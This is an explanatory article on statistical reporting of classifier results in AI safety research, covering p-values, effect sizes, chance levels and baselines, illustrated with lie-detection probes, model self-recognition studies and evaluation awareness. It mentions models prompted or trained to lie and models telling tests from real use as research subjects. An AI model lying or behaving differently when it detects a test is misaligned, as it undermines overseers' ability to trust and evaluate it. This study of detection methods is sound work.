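# How far above chance: reporting and reading classifier results in AI safety research

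## Classifiers, chance and significance tests

A classifier is a procedure that sorts cases into classes. A spam filter is one, and so is a doctor's rule for reading a blood test. AI safety researchers study how AI systems could cause harm and how to prevent it. They use classifiers to answer questions about language models, the systems behind chatbots, such as whether a model is lying or can tell that somebody is testing it. They often report that a classifier did "significantly better than chance". This means that a statistical test found evidence of some signal in the data, but it gives very little information about how strong the signal is.

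Measuring the strength takes a few concepts, and one example can illustrate them all. In it, a language model has answered a question, and somebody wants to know whether the answer is a lie.

### From a question to labelled cases

Researchers first have to decide what counts as a lie. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) uses a common definition of lying as making a false statement while believing it to be false. A model trained to claim that the sky is green therefore lies only if it still believes otherwise. It might instead have come to accept the claim, or have learned the phrase as a reflex. The definition is broader than everyday usage, which normally requires an intention to deceive.

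Researchers can't directly observe what a model believes, so they use its answers under other conditions as a proxy. In the lie-detection data behind *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026), a reply counts as a lie if the model was instructed to deceive and gave a wrong answer on a statement it otherwise gets right. For part of their test material, Cooney and colleagues similarly ask the model trivia questions under a neutral prompt, keep the ones it answers correctly, then ask them again under prompts that encourage either honesty or lying.

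The result is a set of cases, each consisting of a query and the model's reply, labelled "lie" or "honest". This makes the question a two-class problem. By convention, the positive class is the one the researcher is looking for, even if it is undesirable, so here a lie is a positive and an honest answer is a negative.

Every later result measures agreement with these labels. Cooney and colleagues warn that some prompts, such as those that ask for role-play, may lead a model to sincerely adopt the false belief. A detector that correctly doesn't flag such an answer would be scored as making an error.

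The classifier can take several forms. A probe is a small classifier trained on a language model's activations, the internal numbers the model computes while producing its answer. Another kind of detector asks the model unrelated yes-or-no questions after the suspect answer and uses the probabilities the model assigns to "yes" and "no". A third kind is a judge, a second language model that reads the first model's written reasoning and outputs a verdict.

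Most of these methods produce a score for each case, a number that should run higher for lies than for honest answers. To turn scores into verdicts, the researcher picks a threshold and flags every case that scores above it. (A judge that only answers yes or no delivers the verdict directly, with no score to inspect.)

### The two-by-two table

Suppose researchers run a lie detector on 100 lies and 100 honest answers, with scores between 0 and 1 and a threshold of 0.5. These figures are invented but not unusual.

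| | Flagged as a lie | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lie | 70 | 30 | 100 |
| Honest answer | 50 | 50 | 100 |
| Total | 120 | 80 | 200 |

Accuracy is the share of all verdicts that are right. The detector flagged 70 lies and did not flag 50 honest answers, so 120 of its 200 verdicts were right, an accuracy of 0.60.

Three other rates come from reading the table one row at a time:

- The true-positive rate (TPR) is the share of real positives that the classifier flags: 70 of 100 lies, or 0.70.
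- The false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of real negatives that it wrongly flags: 50 of 100 honest answers, or 0.50.
- The true-negative rate (TNR) is one minus the false-positive rate, also 0.50 in this table.

Medical writers and many statisticians call the true-positive rate "sensitivity" and the true-negative rate "specificity". *ROC Analysis* (Flach, 2016) gives both sets of names.

This detector wrongly flags half of all honest answers, which can be seen from the row-by-row rates but not from the accuracy. The rates also depend on the threshold. If the researchers raise it from 0.5 to 0.8, the detector flags only 30 lies and 10 honest answers, so the true-positive rate falls to 0.30 and the false-positive rate to 0.10. Accuracy is (30 + 90) / 200, which is still 0.60. Yet the detector would behave very differently in use, since at 0.5 it catches most lies but often flags honest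 answers, while at 0.8 it misses most lies and seldom flags an honest answer.

Prevalence is the share of positives among the cases. It is 50% in the table because the researchers built the test set that way, but lies may well be rarer outside the laboratory. If 100 of 1,000 answers are lies, and the detector keeps its threshold of 0.5 and the same true-positive and false-positive rates, it gets 70 lies and 450 honest answers right. Its accuracy drops to 0.52 solely because the mix of cases has changed. Labelling every answer honest would give an accuracy of 0.90.

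Two metrics avoid this dependence on the mix, and safety papers use both. Balanced accuracy is the average of the true-positive and true-negative rates. Here it is (0.70 + 0.50) / 2 = 0.60 at any prevalence. AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) needs no threshold and is the probability that a randomly chosen positive gets a higher score than a randomly chosen negative, with ties counting half.

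Several other kinds of safety result fit the same table:

- In work on self-recognition, researchers show a model pieces of text and ask whether it wrote them. Its own texts are the positives, other writers' texts are the negatives, and the model's answer is the flag.
- Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to tell a test from real use. The positives are transcripts of tests and the negatives are transcripts of ordinary use.
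- Developers also employ language models as judges that flag violations, for instance replies that break a content rule. There the positives are the replies that really do break it, usually according to human reviewers.

The language model under study is sometimes the thing that the classifier examines and sometimes the classifier itself. The arithmetic doesn't change.

### Testing for chance

The chance level of a metric is the value it takes when the classifier's output carries no information about the class. Suppose a classifier flags 120 of the table's 200 answers at random. On average, 60 of the flags would land on lies and 60 on honest answers. The true-positive and false-positive rates would both be 0.60, and accuracy and balanced accuracy would both be 0.50.

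That is only the average, and on any one attempt the clerk might catch 57 lies, or 64. The real detector caught 70, and a sceptic can fairly suggest that it was also flagging blindly and got lucky. A significance test calculates how likely blind flagging would be to catch at least 70 lies.

The test starts from the sceptic's position, the hypothesis of chance performance (statisticians call such a starting point the null hypothesis). If it is true, the 120 flags are a random draw from the 200 answers, and the probability that exactly k of them land on lies is

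C(100, k) × C(100, 120 − k) / C(200, 120),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things out of n. The results cluster around 60, with a standard deviation of about 3.5. Adding up the probabilities for 70 lies, 71 lies and so on to 100 gives roughly 0.003. A blindfolded clerk would match or beat the detector about three times in a thousand.

That 0.003 is the p-value. The American Statistical Association's 2016 statement, presented by Wasserstein and Lazar in *The ASA's Statement on p-Values*, informally defines a p-value as the probability, under a specified statistical model, that a summary of the data would be equal to or more extreme than its observed value. Here the model is the blindfolded clerk and the summary is the number of lies among the flags. This test is one-sided because it counts only results better than chance. A two-sided test would also count results equally far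 below chance, giving a p-value of about 0.006.

Researchers then compare the p-value with a cut-off called the significance level, which is 0.05 by convention. Since 0.003 is smaller, the paper reports that the detector performs significantly better than chance.

Researchers use the 5% figure only out of habit. Ronald Fisher, the statistician most closely associated with the p-value, first proposed a level like 0.05 as a sign that a result deserved further attention, and later advised researchers to report the p-value itself, according to a history in *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals* (Lytsy, Johansson and colleagues, 2026). Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson instead wanted a rule, fixed in advance, that would limit how often a researcher rejects a true hypothesis over many repetitions. Researchers today blend the two ideas.

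The cut-off can also make significance depend on a single lie, a difference that should not matter to anyone choosing a lie detector. If the detector's 120 flags had included 67 lies, the p-value would have been about 0.03 and the result significant. With 66 lies, it would have been just under 0.06, and the paper would have had to report that the detector was not significantly better than chance.

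### What the p-value is not

The calculation of a p-value assumes that the detector is useless, so a p-value of 0.003 doesn't mean there is a 0.3% probability that the detector is useless. This misreading is very common. Lytsy and colleagues reviewed 55 studies of how people interpret statistical results and repeatedly found it among trained researchers as well as students.

The two quantities can be far apart. Suppose researchers try 1,000 ideas for lie detectors, of which 900 carry no information and 100 carry some, and the test picks up a real signal 80% of the time. At the 5% level, 45 of the useless detectors pass by luck, along with 80 of the informative ones. Of the 125 detectors that test as "significantly better than chance", 45 (36%) are therefore useless. If half of the original ideas had been informative, the share would have been about 6%. The probability that a detector is useless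 depends on how promising the idea was beforehand, which the p-value does not measure.

The p-value also doesn't measure how good the detector is. Suppose the researchers repeat the experiment with 1,000 lies and 1,000 honest answers and get the same rates, 0.70 and 0.50. The p-value falls from 0.003 to far less than one in a billion because there is more evidence, but the detector still flags half of the honest answers as lies. Wasserstein and Lazar make the general point that any effect, however tiny, can produce a small p-value if the sample is large enough.

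A p-value is calculated "under a specified statistical model". In *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power*, Greenland, Senn and colleagues (2016) stress that it tests every assumption behind the calculation at once, including some that papers rarely state. The clerk's calculation assumes that the 200 answers are independent. If they come from 20 questions, each asked ten times, the answers may be correlated, and the p-value of 0.003 may be much too low. The calculation also assumes that nobody selected this result because it looked good.

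Selecting the best of several probes can make a chance result look significant. A language model processes text in a series of layers, and a researcher can train a probe on each. If 20 such probes all carry no information, and their results are independent, the probability that at least one passes at the 5% level is 1 − 0.95^20, or about 64%. *A Review of and Best Practices for Comparing Machine Learning Models* (Williams, 2026) gives this formula and a standard remedy, the Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance level by the number of tests. For 20 probes, the cut-off becomes 0.0025. If the lie detector in the table was the best of 20, its p-value of 0.003 is slightly too high to pass.

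The test still has value despite these limits. Statisticians have argued for years about whether to drop the phrase "statistically significant", and a task force set up in 2019 by the president of the American Statistical Association (ASA) opposed abandoning the tests. The *ASA President's Task Force Statement on Statistical Significance and Replicability* calls p-values and significance tests important tools when researchers apply and interpret them properly. It adds that such results assess an effect relative to sampling variation, and not necessarily its practical significance. The lie detector's test result seems best read the same way, as reasonable evidence that the detector's performance wasn't just luck, but poor evidence of how good the detector is.

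### Effect size and the gap over chance

Statisticians use an effect size to measure how large a difference is, as distinct from how certain it is that the difference exists. Williams quotes the psychologist Jacob Cohen, who defined effect size as "the degree to which the phenomenon is present in a population".

The distinction is easiest to see in a formula. In the table, the true-positive rate exceeds the false-positive rate by 0.20. Under the hypothesis of chance performance the two rates would still differ a little from one run to the next, and the typical size of that difference, its standard error, is

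√(0.6 × 0.4 × (1/100 + 1/100)) ≈ 0.069,

where 0.6 is the share of all answers that the detector flagged and the two hundreds are the numbers of lies and honest answers. The observed difference is 0.20 / 0.069, or about 2.9 standard errors, and a ratio that large is what makes the p-value small. With 1,000 answers of each kind the standard error shrinks to about 0.022 and the ratio climbs to 9. The number of cases enters the formula only through the standard error. The 0.20 on top is an effect size, and collecting more data does not systematically push it up or down.

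The natural effect size for a classifier is its gap over chance, which is the measured value of a metric minus its chance level. The lie detector has a balanced accuracy of 0.60 and the chance level is 0.50, so its gap is 0.10. A perfect detector would have a gap of 0.50. The same calculation works for AUROC, whose chance level is also 0.50. Either gap is an estimate from a limited number of answers, so it needs a confidence interval, which is a range of values for the true gap that are compatible with the data at a stated level, usually 95%.

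## What a significance verdict leaves out

Researchers can test a classifier's accuracy in the same way as the difference between its true-positive and false-positive rates, by dividing the gap over chance by its standard error. For pure guessing on n cases, half of them positives, the standard error is √(0.25/n), where 0.25 is 0.5 × 0.5. The ratio is the test statistic, z:

z = (accuracy − 0.5) / √(0.25/n) = 2 × gap × √n.

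In a two-sided test at the 5% level, a classifier counts as significantly better than chance if z is above 1.96. (The formula assumes a chance level of 0.5, which doesn't suit every test set.)

Because z is a product of the gap and the square root of n, a large z can come from a good classifier or from many test cases. A classifier with half the gap reaches the same z on four times as many cases.

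### How the weaker classifier can pass

Suppose two lie detectors each have their own balanced test set. Detector A gets 51% of 40,000 answers right. Its gap above chance is 0.01 and the standard error is 0.0025, so z is 4 and the two-sided p-value is about 0.00006. Detector B gets 26 of 40 answers right, or 65%. Its gap is 0.15 and the standard error is 0.079, so z is only 1.9. With so few cases, it is safer to calculate the p-value exactly. A guesser gets 26 or more right with probability 0.040, so the two-sided p-value is 0.08. A is therefore significantly better than chance and B isn't, even though B's gap is fifteen times as large.

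Yet B looks like the better detector. On the next 1,000 balanced cases, A should get about 510 right, ten more than expected from guessing. B should get about 650 right if its measured accuracy holds up. It may not, because 40 cases are too few to estimate accuracy precisely, and B could turn out to be hardly better than guessing. That uncertainty is a better reason to test B on more cases than to choose A.

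The next table gives the smallest number of right answers that passes an exact two-sided test at the 5% level.

| Cases | Right answers needed | Accuracy | Gap over chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 27 | 67.5% | 0.175 |
| 100 | 61 | 61.0% | 0.110 |
| 1,000 | 532 | 53.2% | 0.032 |
| 10,000 | 5,099 | 51.0% | 0.010 |
| 40,000 | 20,197 | 50.5% | 0.005 |

"Significantly better than chance" can therefore mean at least 67.5% in one paper and at least 50.5% in another. Readers can't tell which without knowing the number of test cases. Researchers who study language models can often generate thousands of cases, and with that many, almost any real signal will be statistically significant.

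### A reanalysis of unconscious lie detection

People are bad at detecting lies. In *Unconscious lie detection as an example of a widespread fallacy*, Franz and von Luxburg (2014) cite a 2006 estimate by the psychologists Bond and DePaulo that human lie judgements are about 54% accurate, and call this essentially as good as flipping a coin. But by the table above, 54% accuracy on 1,000 judgements would be significantly better than chance.

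In 2014 Leanne ten Brinke and two colleagues reported that people detect lies much better unconsciously than consciously. Their participants watched videos of two suspects, one lying and one telling the truth. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Response Times Do Not Imply Accurate Unconscious Lie Detection*, half of the suspects had stolen a $100 bill from a bookshelf, and all of them were told to deny the theft. When participants judged the suspects directly, they were right 49.6% of the time.

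The experimenters then tried an indirect measure. They flashed a photograph of a suspect too briefly for participants to notice it, then showed a word such as "honest" or "deceitful", which participants sorted under "truth" or "lie". Participants were on average 4.4 milliseconds faster when the word matched the suspect, for instance when "deceitful" followed the face of a liar. The difference was significant, with t(65) = 2.22 and p = 0.03. (The t statistic is similar to z and is used for averages, and 65 is the number of participants minus one.) Ten Brinke and colleagues concluded that people make "accurate unconscious assessments" of liars, which conscious thought can spoil. The press covered the study widely, and the BBC told readers in a headline to trust their instinct.

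Franz and von Luxburg could check this conclusion because the journal had an open-data policy. They reasoned that if the reaction times reflect an accurate judgement, then a classifier should be able to take the time from a single trial and tell whether the word matched the suspect. A fast response would indicate a match and a slow one a mismatch, so all the classifier needs is a threshold. They set it in three ways:

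- They put the threshold at each participant's median reaction time, which they prove is the best choice if the times follow normal or lognormal distributions with the same spread. This classifier was right 50.6% of the time.
- They picked the threshold that made the fewest errors on a random half of a participant's trials and scored it on the other half, repeating this ten times. The average accuracy was 49.3%.
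- They tried every possible threshold on all of a participant's trials and kept the best. This flatters the classifier, since the same data both choose the threshold and score it, so the result is a ceiling. It was 53.7%.

Even the ceiling was just below the 54% that ten Brinke and colleagues had called "detection incompetence".

A significant difference and a useless classifier can come from the same data because an average is much less noisy than a single trial. One person's reaction times had a standard deviation of 146.5 ms, mostly for reasons unrelated to the photograph. In an average over many trials, the fast and slow responses largely cancel out. The 66 participants each did about 180 trials of each kind, or about 11,880 per kind. The standard error of each average is therefore about 146.5 / √11,880 ≈ 1.3 ms, and that of the difference between two averages is √2 times as large, or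 1.9 ms. The standard error of the difference in the real data was 2.0 ms. Dividing the 4.4 ms difference by 2.0 ms gives a t statistic of 2.2.

The classifier has to judge one trial at a time, so none of this averaging helps it. Put the threshold halfway between the two averages, 2.2 ms from each. If the times are normally distributed, the share of trials that fall on the correct side is

Φ(2.2 / 146.5) = Φ(0.015) ≈ 0.506,

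where Φ(x) is the share of a normal distribution that lies below a point x standard deviations above its mean. This matches the accuracy of the median classifier. With 100 times as many participants and the same 4.4 ms difference, t would be about 22 and the accuracy would still be 50.6%.

Franz and von Luxburg give the example of guessing people's sex from their weight. Men weigh more than women on average, and a modest sample would show the difference, but the two distributions overlap so much that weight alone is a poor guide to any one person's sex.

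Reporting an effect size may not prevent the mistake, because it may be the effect size of the wrong thing. Ten Brinke and colleagues reported Cohen's d, which is a difference between averages divided by a standard deviation. Williams points out that, unlike t, it doesn't include √n. But they calculated their value of 0.27 after averaging each participant's trials, so it describes how consistently the small speed-up appeared from person to person. The d for single trials, which determines how well a classifier can do, was about 0.03.

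Franz and von Luxburg agree that if the averages really differ, the classifier must be better than chance, and enough trials would show it. But they think this misses the point, because an accuracy of only 51% could be significantly above chance. Showing that an unconscious process is accurate requires an accuracy well above chance, and well above what people achieve when asked directly.

A better objection is that one reaction time is a very noisy measure of what the mind is doing, and combining several from the same suspect might give a good judgement. Averaging does help a classifier when the measurements are of the same case. In the published version of their commentary, Franz and von Luxburg report that they tried this, and that the distributions for liars and truth-tellers overlapped too heavily however they aggregated the trials. They claim only that this study gives no evidence of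 a superior ability, not that unconscious lie detection is impossible. The journal invited ten Brinke and colleagues to submit a rebuttal, but they declined, saying they hoped methodological experts would take up the question.

The same inference is common in research on unconscious processing. Franz and von Luxburg describe a well-known 1998 study by Stanislas Dehaene and colleagues, in which a hidden number significantly affected participants' reaction times and brain activity. Participants could hardly tell whether the number was above or below 5, with accuracies of 52.6% and 54% in two direct tasks. A rough calculation from the published histogram of reaction times gives an accuracy of 55%, barely better than the direct answers. *Missing Evidence for Implicit Recognition* applies the proper comparison to 20 studies of another effect, in which people respond faster to visual layouts they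 have seen before but can barely recognise them when asked. The preregistered reanalysis found no evidence that the reaction times contained more information than the direct answers.

A paper on language models could easily repeat the mistake. Suppose a probe's average score is 0.05 standard deviations higher on lies than on honest answers, with 5,000 of each. The difference is 2.5 standard errors, and p is about 0.01. If the scores are normally distributed, the best threshold classifies 51% of the answers correctly.

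### Three errors in reading the verdict

The error in the lie-detection study is reading "significant" as "good". The same error is easy to make with small samples, where a significant result usually comes with an impressive accuracy that is likely exaggerated. For example, a detector with a true accuracy of 55% needs 27 right answers on a 40-case test set to reach significance, which happens about 7.5% of the time. Whenever it does, its measured accuracy is at least 67.5%, so the reported gap above chance is at least three and a half times the real one. If researchers publish only significant results, readers will see only the exaggerated gaps. The statistician Andrew Gelman (2017) partly blames the replication crisis in science on using significance tests to study small effects with noisy data, where apparent success comes easily.

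The opposite error is to read "not significant" as "at chance". With 40 cases, a detector must get at least 27 right to pass the test. A detector with a true accuracy of 65% does so with a probability of only about 0.44, so it fails more often than it passes. This probability, called the power of the test, rises to about 0.83 with 100 cases.

Wasserstein and Lazar warn in the American Statistical Association's 2016 statement that a relatively large p-value is not evidence for the null hypothesis, because many other hypotheses may fit the data equally well or better. For example, Detector B's 26 right answers out of 40 are about six times as probable if its true accuracy is 65% as they are if it is guessing. Even an accuracy of 78% fits them about as well as guessing does. Evidence that a detector is at or near chance has to come from a confidence interval narrow enough to rule out the accuracies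 that would matter.

People also rank two classifiers by their significance verdicts, treating the one that passed as better than the one that failed. Gelman and another statistician, Hal Stern, give an example with two estimates, 25 and 10, each with a standard error of 10. The 25 is significantly different from zero and the 10 isn't, but the difference between them is 15 with a standard error of 14, so it isn't significant.

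Two results with very different p-values may not differ significantly from each other, which is a larger problem than the arbitrariness of a cut-off at 0.05. *It's not just p=0.048 vs. p=0.052* (2019) compares p-values of 0.2 and 0.005. Most researchers would regard the first as no evidence and the second as very strong evidence. The corresponding z values are 1.28 and 2.81, and if they come from two identical experiments, the difference between them is only about 1.1 standard errors. For example, two probes could have separate test sets of 400 balanced cases, with one getting 213 right (p ≈ 0.2) and the other 228 (p ≈ 0.005). The p-value for the difference between them is about 0.29.

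Researchers who want to rank two classifiers should compare them directly, ideally on the same cases. Williams describes a standard method, McNemar's test, which uses only the cases that one classifier gets right and the other gets wrong. If the two are equally accurate, each should be right on about half of these. Suppose the two probes had scored 213 and 228 on the same 400 cases. If they disagreed on 45 cases, with the higher-scoring probe right on 30 and the other on 15, the p-value would be about 0.04. If they disagreed on 175, split 95 to 80, it would be about 0.29. Testing each probe separately against chance would give the same verdicts in both situations, so it can't settle which probe is better.

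### What the test is good for

Gelman co-wrote the 2019 article *Abandon Statistical Significance*, but in *(Trying to) clear up a misunderstanding about decision analysis and significance testing* (2024), he grants that p-values are "not useless". He objects to using significance to screen results.

Sometimes the question is only whether any signal exists. If a developer claims that its model can't tell a test from real use at all, a well-established accuracy of 51% is enough to refute the claim, though it doesn't show that the model can tell them apart reliably.

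Neuroscientists often have questions of this kind. *Better-Than-Chance Classification for Signal Detection* (Rosenblatt, Benjamini and colleagues, 2017) discusses a common method for finding out whether a brain region responds differently to voices and to other sounds. Researchers train a classifier to predict the type of sound from the region's activity, then test whether its accuracy is better than chance. A classifier can't truly beat chance unless the two classes differ in some way, so a significant result is evidence that they do. The researchers don't intend to use the classifier for anything else, so low accuracy needn't bother them.

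Rosenblatt and colleagues object that testing accuracy misses too many real differences. In simulations with 40 cases, accuracy tests generally had less power than tests that directly compare the average activity in the two classes. In real brain scans, a direct comparison found 1,232 regions that distinguish voices from other sounds, while an accuracy test found 441. One reason is that accuracy on 40 cases can only change in steps of 1/40, so it doesn't reflect small changes in the data. Another is that holding back some cases to test the classifier leaves fewer for training it.

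Rosenblatt and colleagues acknowledge that their simulations mostly involve a simple shift in the averages, which the direct tests are designed to find. The direct tests' advantage shrank when the noise was more erratic, and neither kind of test was clearly better for signals in the directions where the data vary least. Still, the results are another reason not to read a non-significant accuracy test as a sign that there is nothing to find.

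They make an exception for medical diagnosis and for devices that people control with their brain activity. There, the researcher needs to know that a particular classifier can extract the information, which only a test of that classifier can show. A lie detector intended for use seems to belong in the same group. It must pass the test, but its usefulness depends on how far above chance it performs.

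The test also guards against mistaking noise for a discovery, provided that researchers account for the number of classifiers they tried. *Beware the Null Hypothesis* (Forman and Cohen, 2005) provides tables of the score that the best of several classifiers must reach, on a test set of a given size, before a researcher can rule out that it is merely the luckiest of a set of random classifiers. The tables cover accuracy and AUROC, among other metrics.

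If detector B was the best of 20 attempts, its 65% accuracy is unremarkable, since the best of 20 independent guessers does at least that well about 56% of the time. The best of 20 would need 30 right answers out of 40, or 75%, to pass at the 5% level (one-sided). With 1,000 cases, it would need only about 54.5%.

Forman and Cohen warn that the risk is especially high when positives or negatives are scarce in the test set. A test set with 10,000 honest answers and 10 lies has only 10 examples for measuring how well a detector catches lies. A detector that flags half of all answers at random will catch 8 or more of the 10 lies about 5% of the time, for a balanced accuracy of around 0.65 or higher.

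## Choosing the chance level and stronger baselines

The lie detectors in the earlier examples were tested on equal numbers of lies and honest answers, so 0.5 was the natural chance level. Test sets with a different mix or number of possible answers need a different one. For example, 60% accuracy is ten percentage points better than flipping a coin on a balanced set of lies and honest answers. If 90% of the answers are honest, it is thirty points worse than calling every answer honest. In a task with ten equally likely answers, it is fifty points better than guessing.

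### Four chance levels

Suppose a test set has 1,000 cases, of which 100 are positives. Researchers could compare a classifier's accuracy with any of these:

- **A fair coin.** It is right on half of all two-class cases, whatever the mix.
- **Always naming the larger class.** This is right on all 900 negatives, for an accuracy of 90%.
- **One in k.** If there are k classes instead of two, guessing evenly among them is right one time in k. With ten classes, that is 10%.
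- **Shuffled labels.** The researcher keeps every verdict the classifier gave, deals out the true labels again at random, and recalculates the accuracy. The average over many shuffles is the chance level.

Shuffling comes closest to the idea of a classifier whose output carries no information, because it breaks the link between verdicts and labels and leaves everything else alone. The result depends on how often the classifier says "yes". If it flags a share q of the cases, and a share p of them are positives, its average accuracy after shuffling is

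p × q + (1 − p) × (1 − q),

which is 0.9 − 0.8q when p is 0.1. A classifier that flags nothing therefore has a chance level of 90%. One that flags a tenth of the cases has a chance level of 82%, and one that flags half has a chance level of 50%.

The larger-class baseline answers a more practical question, which is whether someone who only counts right answers would do better to ignore the classifier. A classifier can carry real information and still lose to it. (Balanced accuracy avoids the problem, since its chance level for two classes is 0.5 at any mix.)

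### Can models recognise their own writing?

*Know Thyself?* (Bai, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2025) tested ten language models on self-recognition. Each model wrote 100 texts of about 100 words and another 100 of about 500 words, giving 1,000 texts of each length. The 20 prompts covered creative writing, technical explanations and opinion essays. In one task, a model then answered yes or no to whether it had generated a text. In the other, it picked the author from a list of all ten models.

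Only a tenth of the texts are a model's own, so always answering "no" in the first task scores 90%. The models averaged 82.1% on the short texts and 72.3% on the long ones, and none scored above 90.0%. Bai and colleagues conclude that the models consistently fail to recognise themselves.

The accuracies alone can't establish that. They show that the models would have been right more often if they had always said "no", but an accuracy of about 82% fits both a model with some ability and a model with none. Here are two invented examples:

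| | Model C | Model D |
|---|---|---|
| True-positive rate | 0.40 | 0.05 |
| False-positive rate | 0.14 | 0.09 |
| Accuracy | 0.81 | 0.82 |
| Accuracy after shuffling | 0.77 | 0.83 |
| Balanced accuracy | 0.63 | 0.48 |

Model C labels 40 of its own 100 texts as its own, along with 126 of the other 900. It is nearly three times as likely to give a text this label if it wrote it, so it has a real but modest ability to recognize its own writing. Model D is slightly more likely to label a text as its own if it didn't write it. Yet D has the higher accuracy, because it labels fewer texts as its own.

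Bai and colleagues also report F1 scores, which combine the share of texts labeled by the model as its own that really were with the share of its own texts that it labeled correctly. All the scores were below 30%. Model C's would be 30.1%, just above that range, so the published results don't rule out a slightly worse model with an accuracy near 82%.

The two rates for each model would settle the matter, but the paper doesn't print them. It does chart how often each model said "yes", and with 10% positives that is enough in principle:

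true-positive rate = (accuracy + share of "yes" answers − 0.9) / 0.2.

However, dividing by 0.2 multiplies any error by five, so misreading a bar in the chart by two percentage points makes the true-positive rate wrong by ten points.

The averages look a lot like guessing. By the shuffling formula, models that claimed texts at random would average 82.1% if they said "yes" to about 10% of them, and 72.3% if they said "yes" to about 22%. This may also explain why accuracy drops on longer texts, which Bai and colleagues find counterintuitive because longer texts should contain more clues to their author. A model's accuracy will fall if it says "yes" more often, even if it recognises its own texts as well as before.

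Gemini 2.5 Flash seems to have done that. The lowest accuracy on the long texts was 11.4%, which is only possible for a model that claimed most of them, and Bai and colleagues name Gemini as the only model that didn't mostly answer "no". Its accuracy on the short texts must have been within the reported range of 47.9% to 90.0%, so its fall to 11.4% would account for 3.7 to 7.9 points of the 9.8-point drop in the average. In this case, accuracy is informative about ability, because with 10% positives, a model that is right only 11.4% of the time can't have a balanced accuracy above 0.51.

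*Style, Not Self* (Barkhordar and Thapa, 2026), a later study, reports the missing rates for a similar task. It asked five models whether they had written particular solutions to Python programming problems. A third of the solutions were the model's own, so always answering "no" would score 66.7%. Raw accuracy ranged from 38% to 67%, mostly because the models differed in how often they claimed authorship. GPT-5 never said "yes" in 1,668 attempts. Balanced accuracy was between 49% and 58% for all 15 combinations of model and problem set, and only two were significantly above 50% after a correction for multiple tests. In the best result, Grok 4 Fast claimed 89% of its own solutions, but also 72% of the others.

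These results support Bai and colleagues' conclusion better than their own accuracies do. However, the results come from code rather than prose, and four of the five models were small, fast or older.

### A gap of 0.9 points

In Bai and colleagues' second task, each of the ten models wrote a tenth of the texts. Guessing names at random or giving the same name every time would therefore be right 10% of the time. The models' overall accuracy was 10.3% on one collection and 10.9% on the other.

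The paper's introduction gives 10.3% for the short texts and 10.9% for the long ones, but its results section swaps the two figures. The introduction is probably right, because its figures match the p-values in the statistical appendix, which are 0.75 for the short texts and 0.34 for the long ones.

Whether 10.9% is significantly above 10% depends on what counts as a case. If each of the 1,000 texts is one independent case, the standard error is √(0.1 × 0.9 / 1,000) ≈ 0.0095. The gap of 0.009 is just under one standard error, which gives the p-value of 0.34. But ten models judged each text, which makes the 10,000 predictions mentioned in the results section. If those were all independent, the standard error would be 0.003, z would be 3, and the p-value would be about 0.003.

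Ten verdicts on the same text are unlikely to be independent, especially since the models shared a strong bias toward the same answers. On the long texts, 97.7% of their answers named a GPT or Claude model, though GPT and Claude models had written only 40% of the texts. A label shuffle can account for this dependence if it reassigns the author labels at random but keeps the ten verdicts on each text together.

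The gap is 0.9 points under either calculation, or nine more correct answers per thousand. Because 90% of the texts each model judged were by other models, the gap doesn't purely measure self-recognition.

### Earlier reports of self-recognition

Bai and colleagues describe the improvements over baseline in earlier work as minimal. This is only partly fair to the best-known study, *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* by Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024). They gave GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 pairs of news summaries and tested whether each model could tell its own from one by a human or another model. All three scored above the chance level of 50%, and GPT-4 reached 73.5%, a gap of 23.5 points. The evidence for the others was weaker. Llama 2 could tell its summaries from those by humans, but not from GPT-3.5's or GPT-4's.

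The two studies also used different tasks. A model shown a pair of texts can compare them and has to claim one, while a model shown a single text can always answer "no". When Panickssery and colleagues tried single summaries, performance fell for all three models, and only GPT-4 could still tell authors apart to a non-trivial degree. GPT-4 was extremely reluctant to claim any summary, including its own. The researchers detected its ability by comparing its confidence in "yes" across summaries instead of counting its answers. In a yes/no task like Bai and colleagues', a model this reluctant could score close to 90% and be indistinguishable from one that couldn't recognize its own text at all.

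St. Amand, Canavan and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Generated Text Recognition*, tried to explain the disagreement by varying the format and the type of text across 13 to 21 models. Accuracy was generally higher with pairs than with single texts, and it differed between tasks such as coding and summarisation. For single texts, they gave the model's own writing and other models' writing equal weight, so answering "no" to everything would score 0.5.

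They also found that models tend to claim whichever text they consider better. Strong models can therefore appear to recognise their own text when it is paired with a weak model's, while weak models score below chance against strong ones. Davidson, Surkov and colleagues (2024) had already suspected this tendency in *Self-Recognition in Language Models*, which tested ten models and found no general or consistent self-recognition.

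This preference for quality may not explain everything. St. Amand and colleagues estimated how accurate each model would be on pairs if its opponent were equally strong by human ratings. For 17 of 23 model configurations, the whole 95% interval was above 0.5. Models may also carry information about authorship that their answers don't reveal. *From Simulation to Enaction* (2026) found that a model's output is less uncertain when it continues from its own text than from another model's. It seems safest to conclude that models are poor at answering whether they wrote a single text, and that some do clearly better than chance on pairs, for reasons that often have little to do with recognising themselves.

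### How selection raises the chance level

Google's Gemma 3 language models have between 26 and 62 layers, depending on size. A researcher who trains a probe on every layer will naturally want to report the best one. Reporting the best of many probes raises the score that a useless method can be expected to reach.

Suppose 32 probes carry no information, and the researcher tests each on 100 balanced items. Each accuracy averages 0.50 with a standard deviation of √(0.25/100) = 0.05. The largest of 32 independent draws from a normal distribution is on average 2.07 standard deviations above the mean, so the best probe will score about

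0.50 + 2.07 × 0.05 ≈ 0.60.

The effective chance level for the best probe is therefore 0.60. Subtracting 0.50 from a best-layer accuracy of 0.60 gives a gap of 0.10 that noise alone would produce. With 1,000 items the effective chance level is about 0.53, and with 10,000 it is about 0.51.

Probes on neighbouring layers tend to make similar errors, so the best of 32 layers usually benefits less from luck than the best of 32 independent probes would. But researchers often also try several training sets, word positions and settings, and they may not report the ones that failed.

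Subtracting 0.60 instead of 0.50 won't correct the estimate, because selection inflates the scores of good probes too. If all 32 probes had a true accuracy of 0.60, the best would score about 0.70. The simplest remedy is to choose the probe using one set of items and score only that probe on a second set held out from the selection. The chance level is then 0.50 again, and the score is a fair estimate of the chosen probe's accuracy.

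Blandfort and Pawar (2026) followed this procedure in *Strangers to Themselves*, a study of whether models can predict their own behaviour. They chose the prompts and settings for each method on one part of their data, fixed their claims in advance, and then scored everything once on the held-out part.

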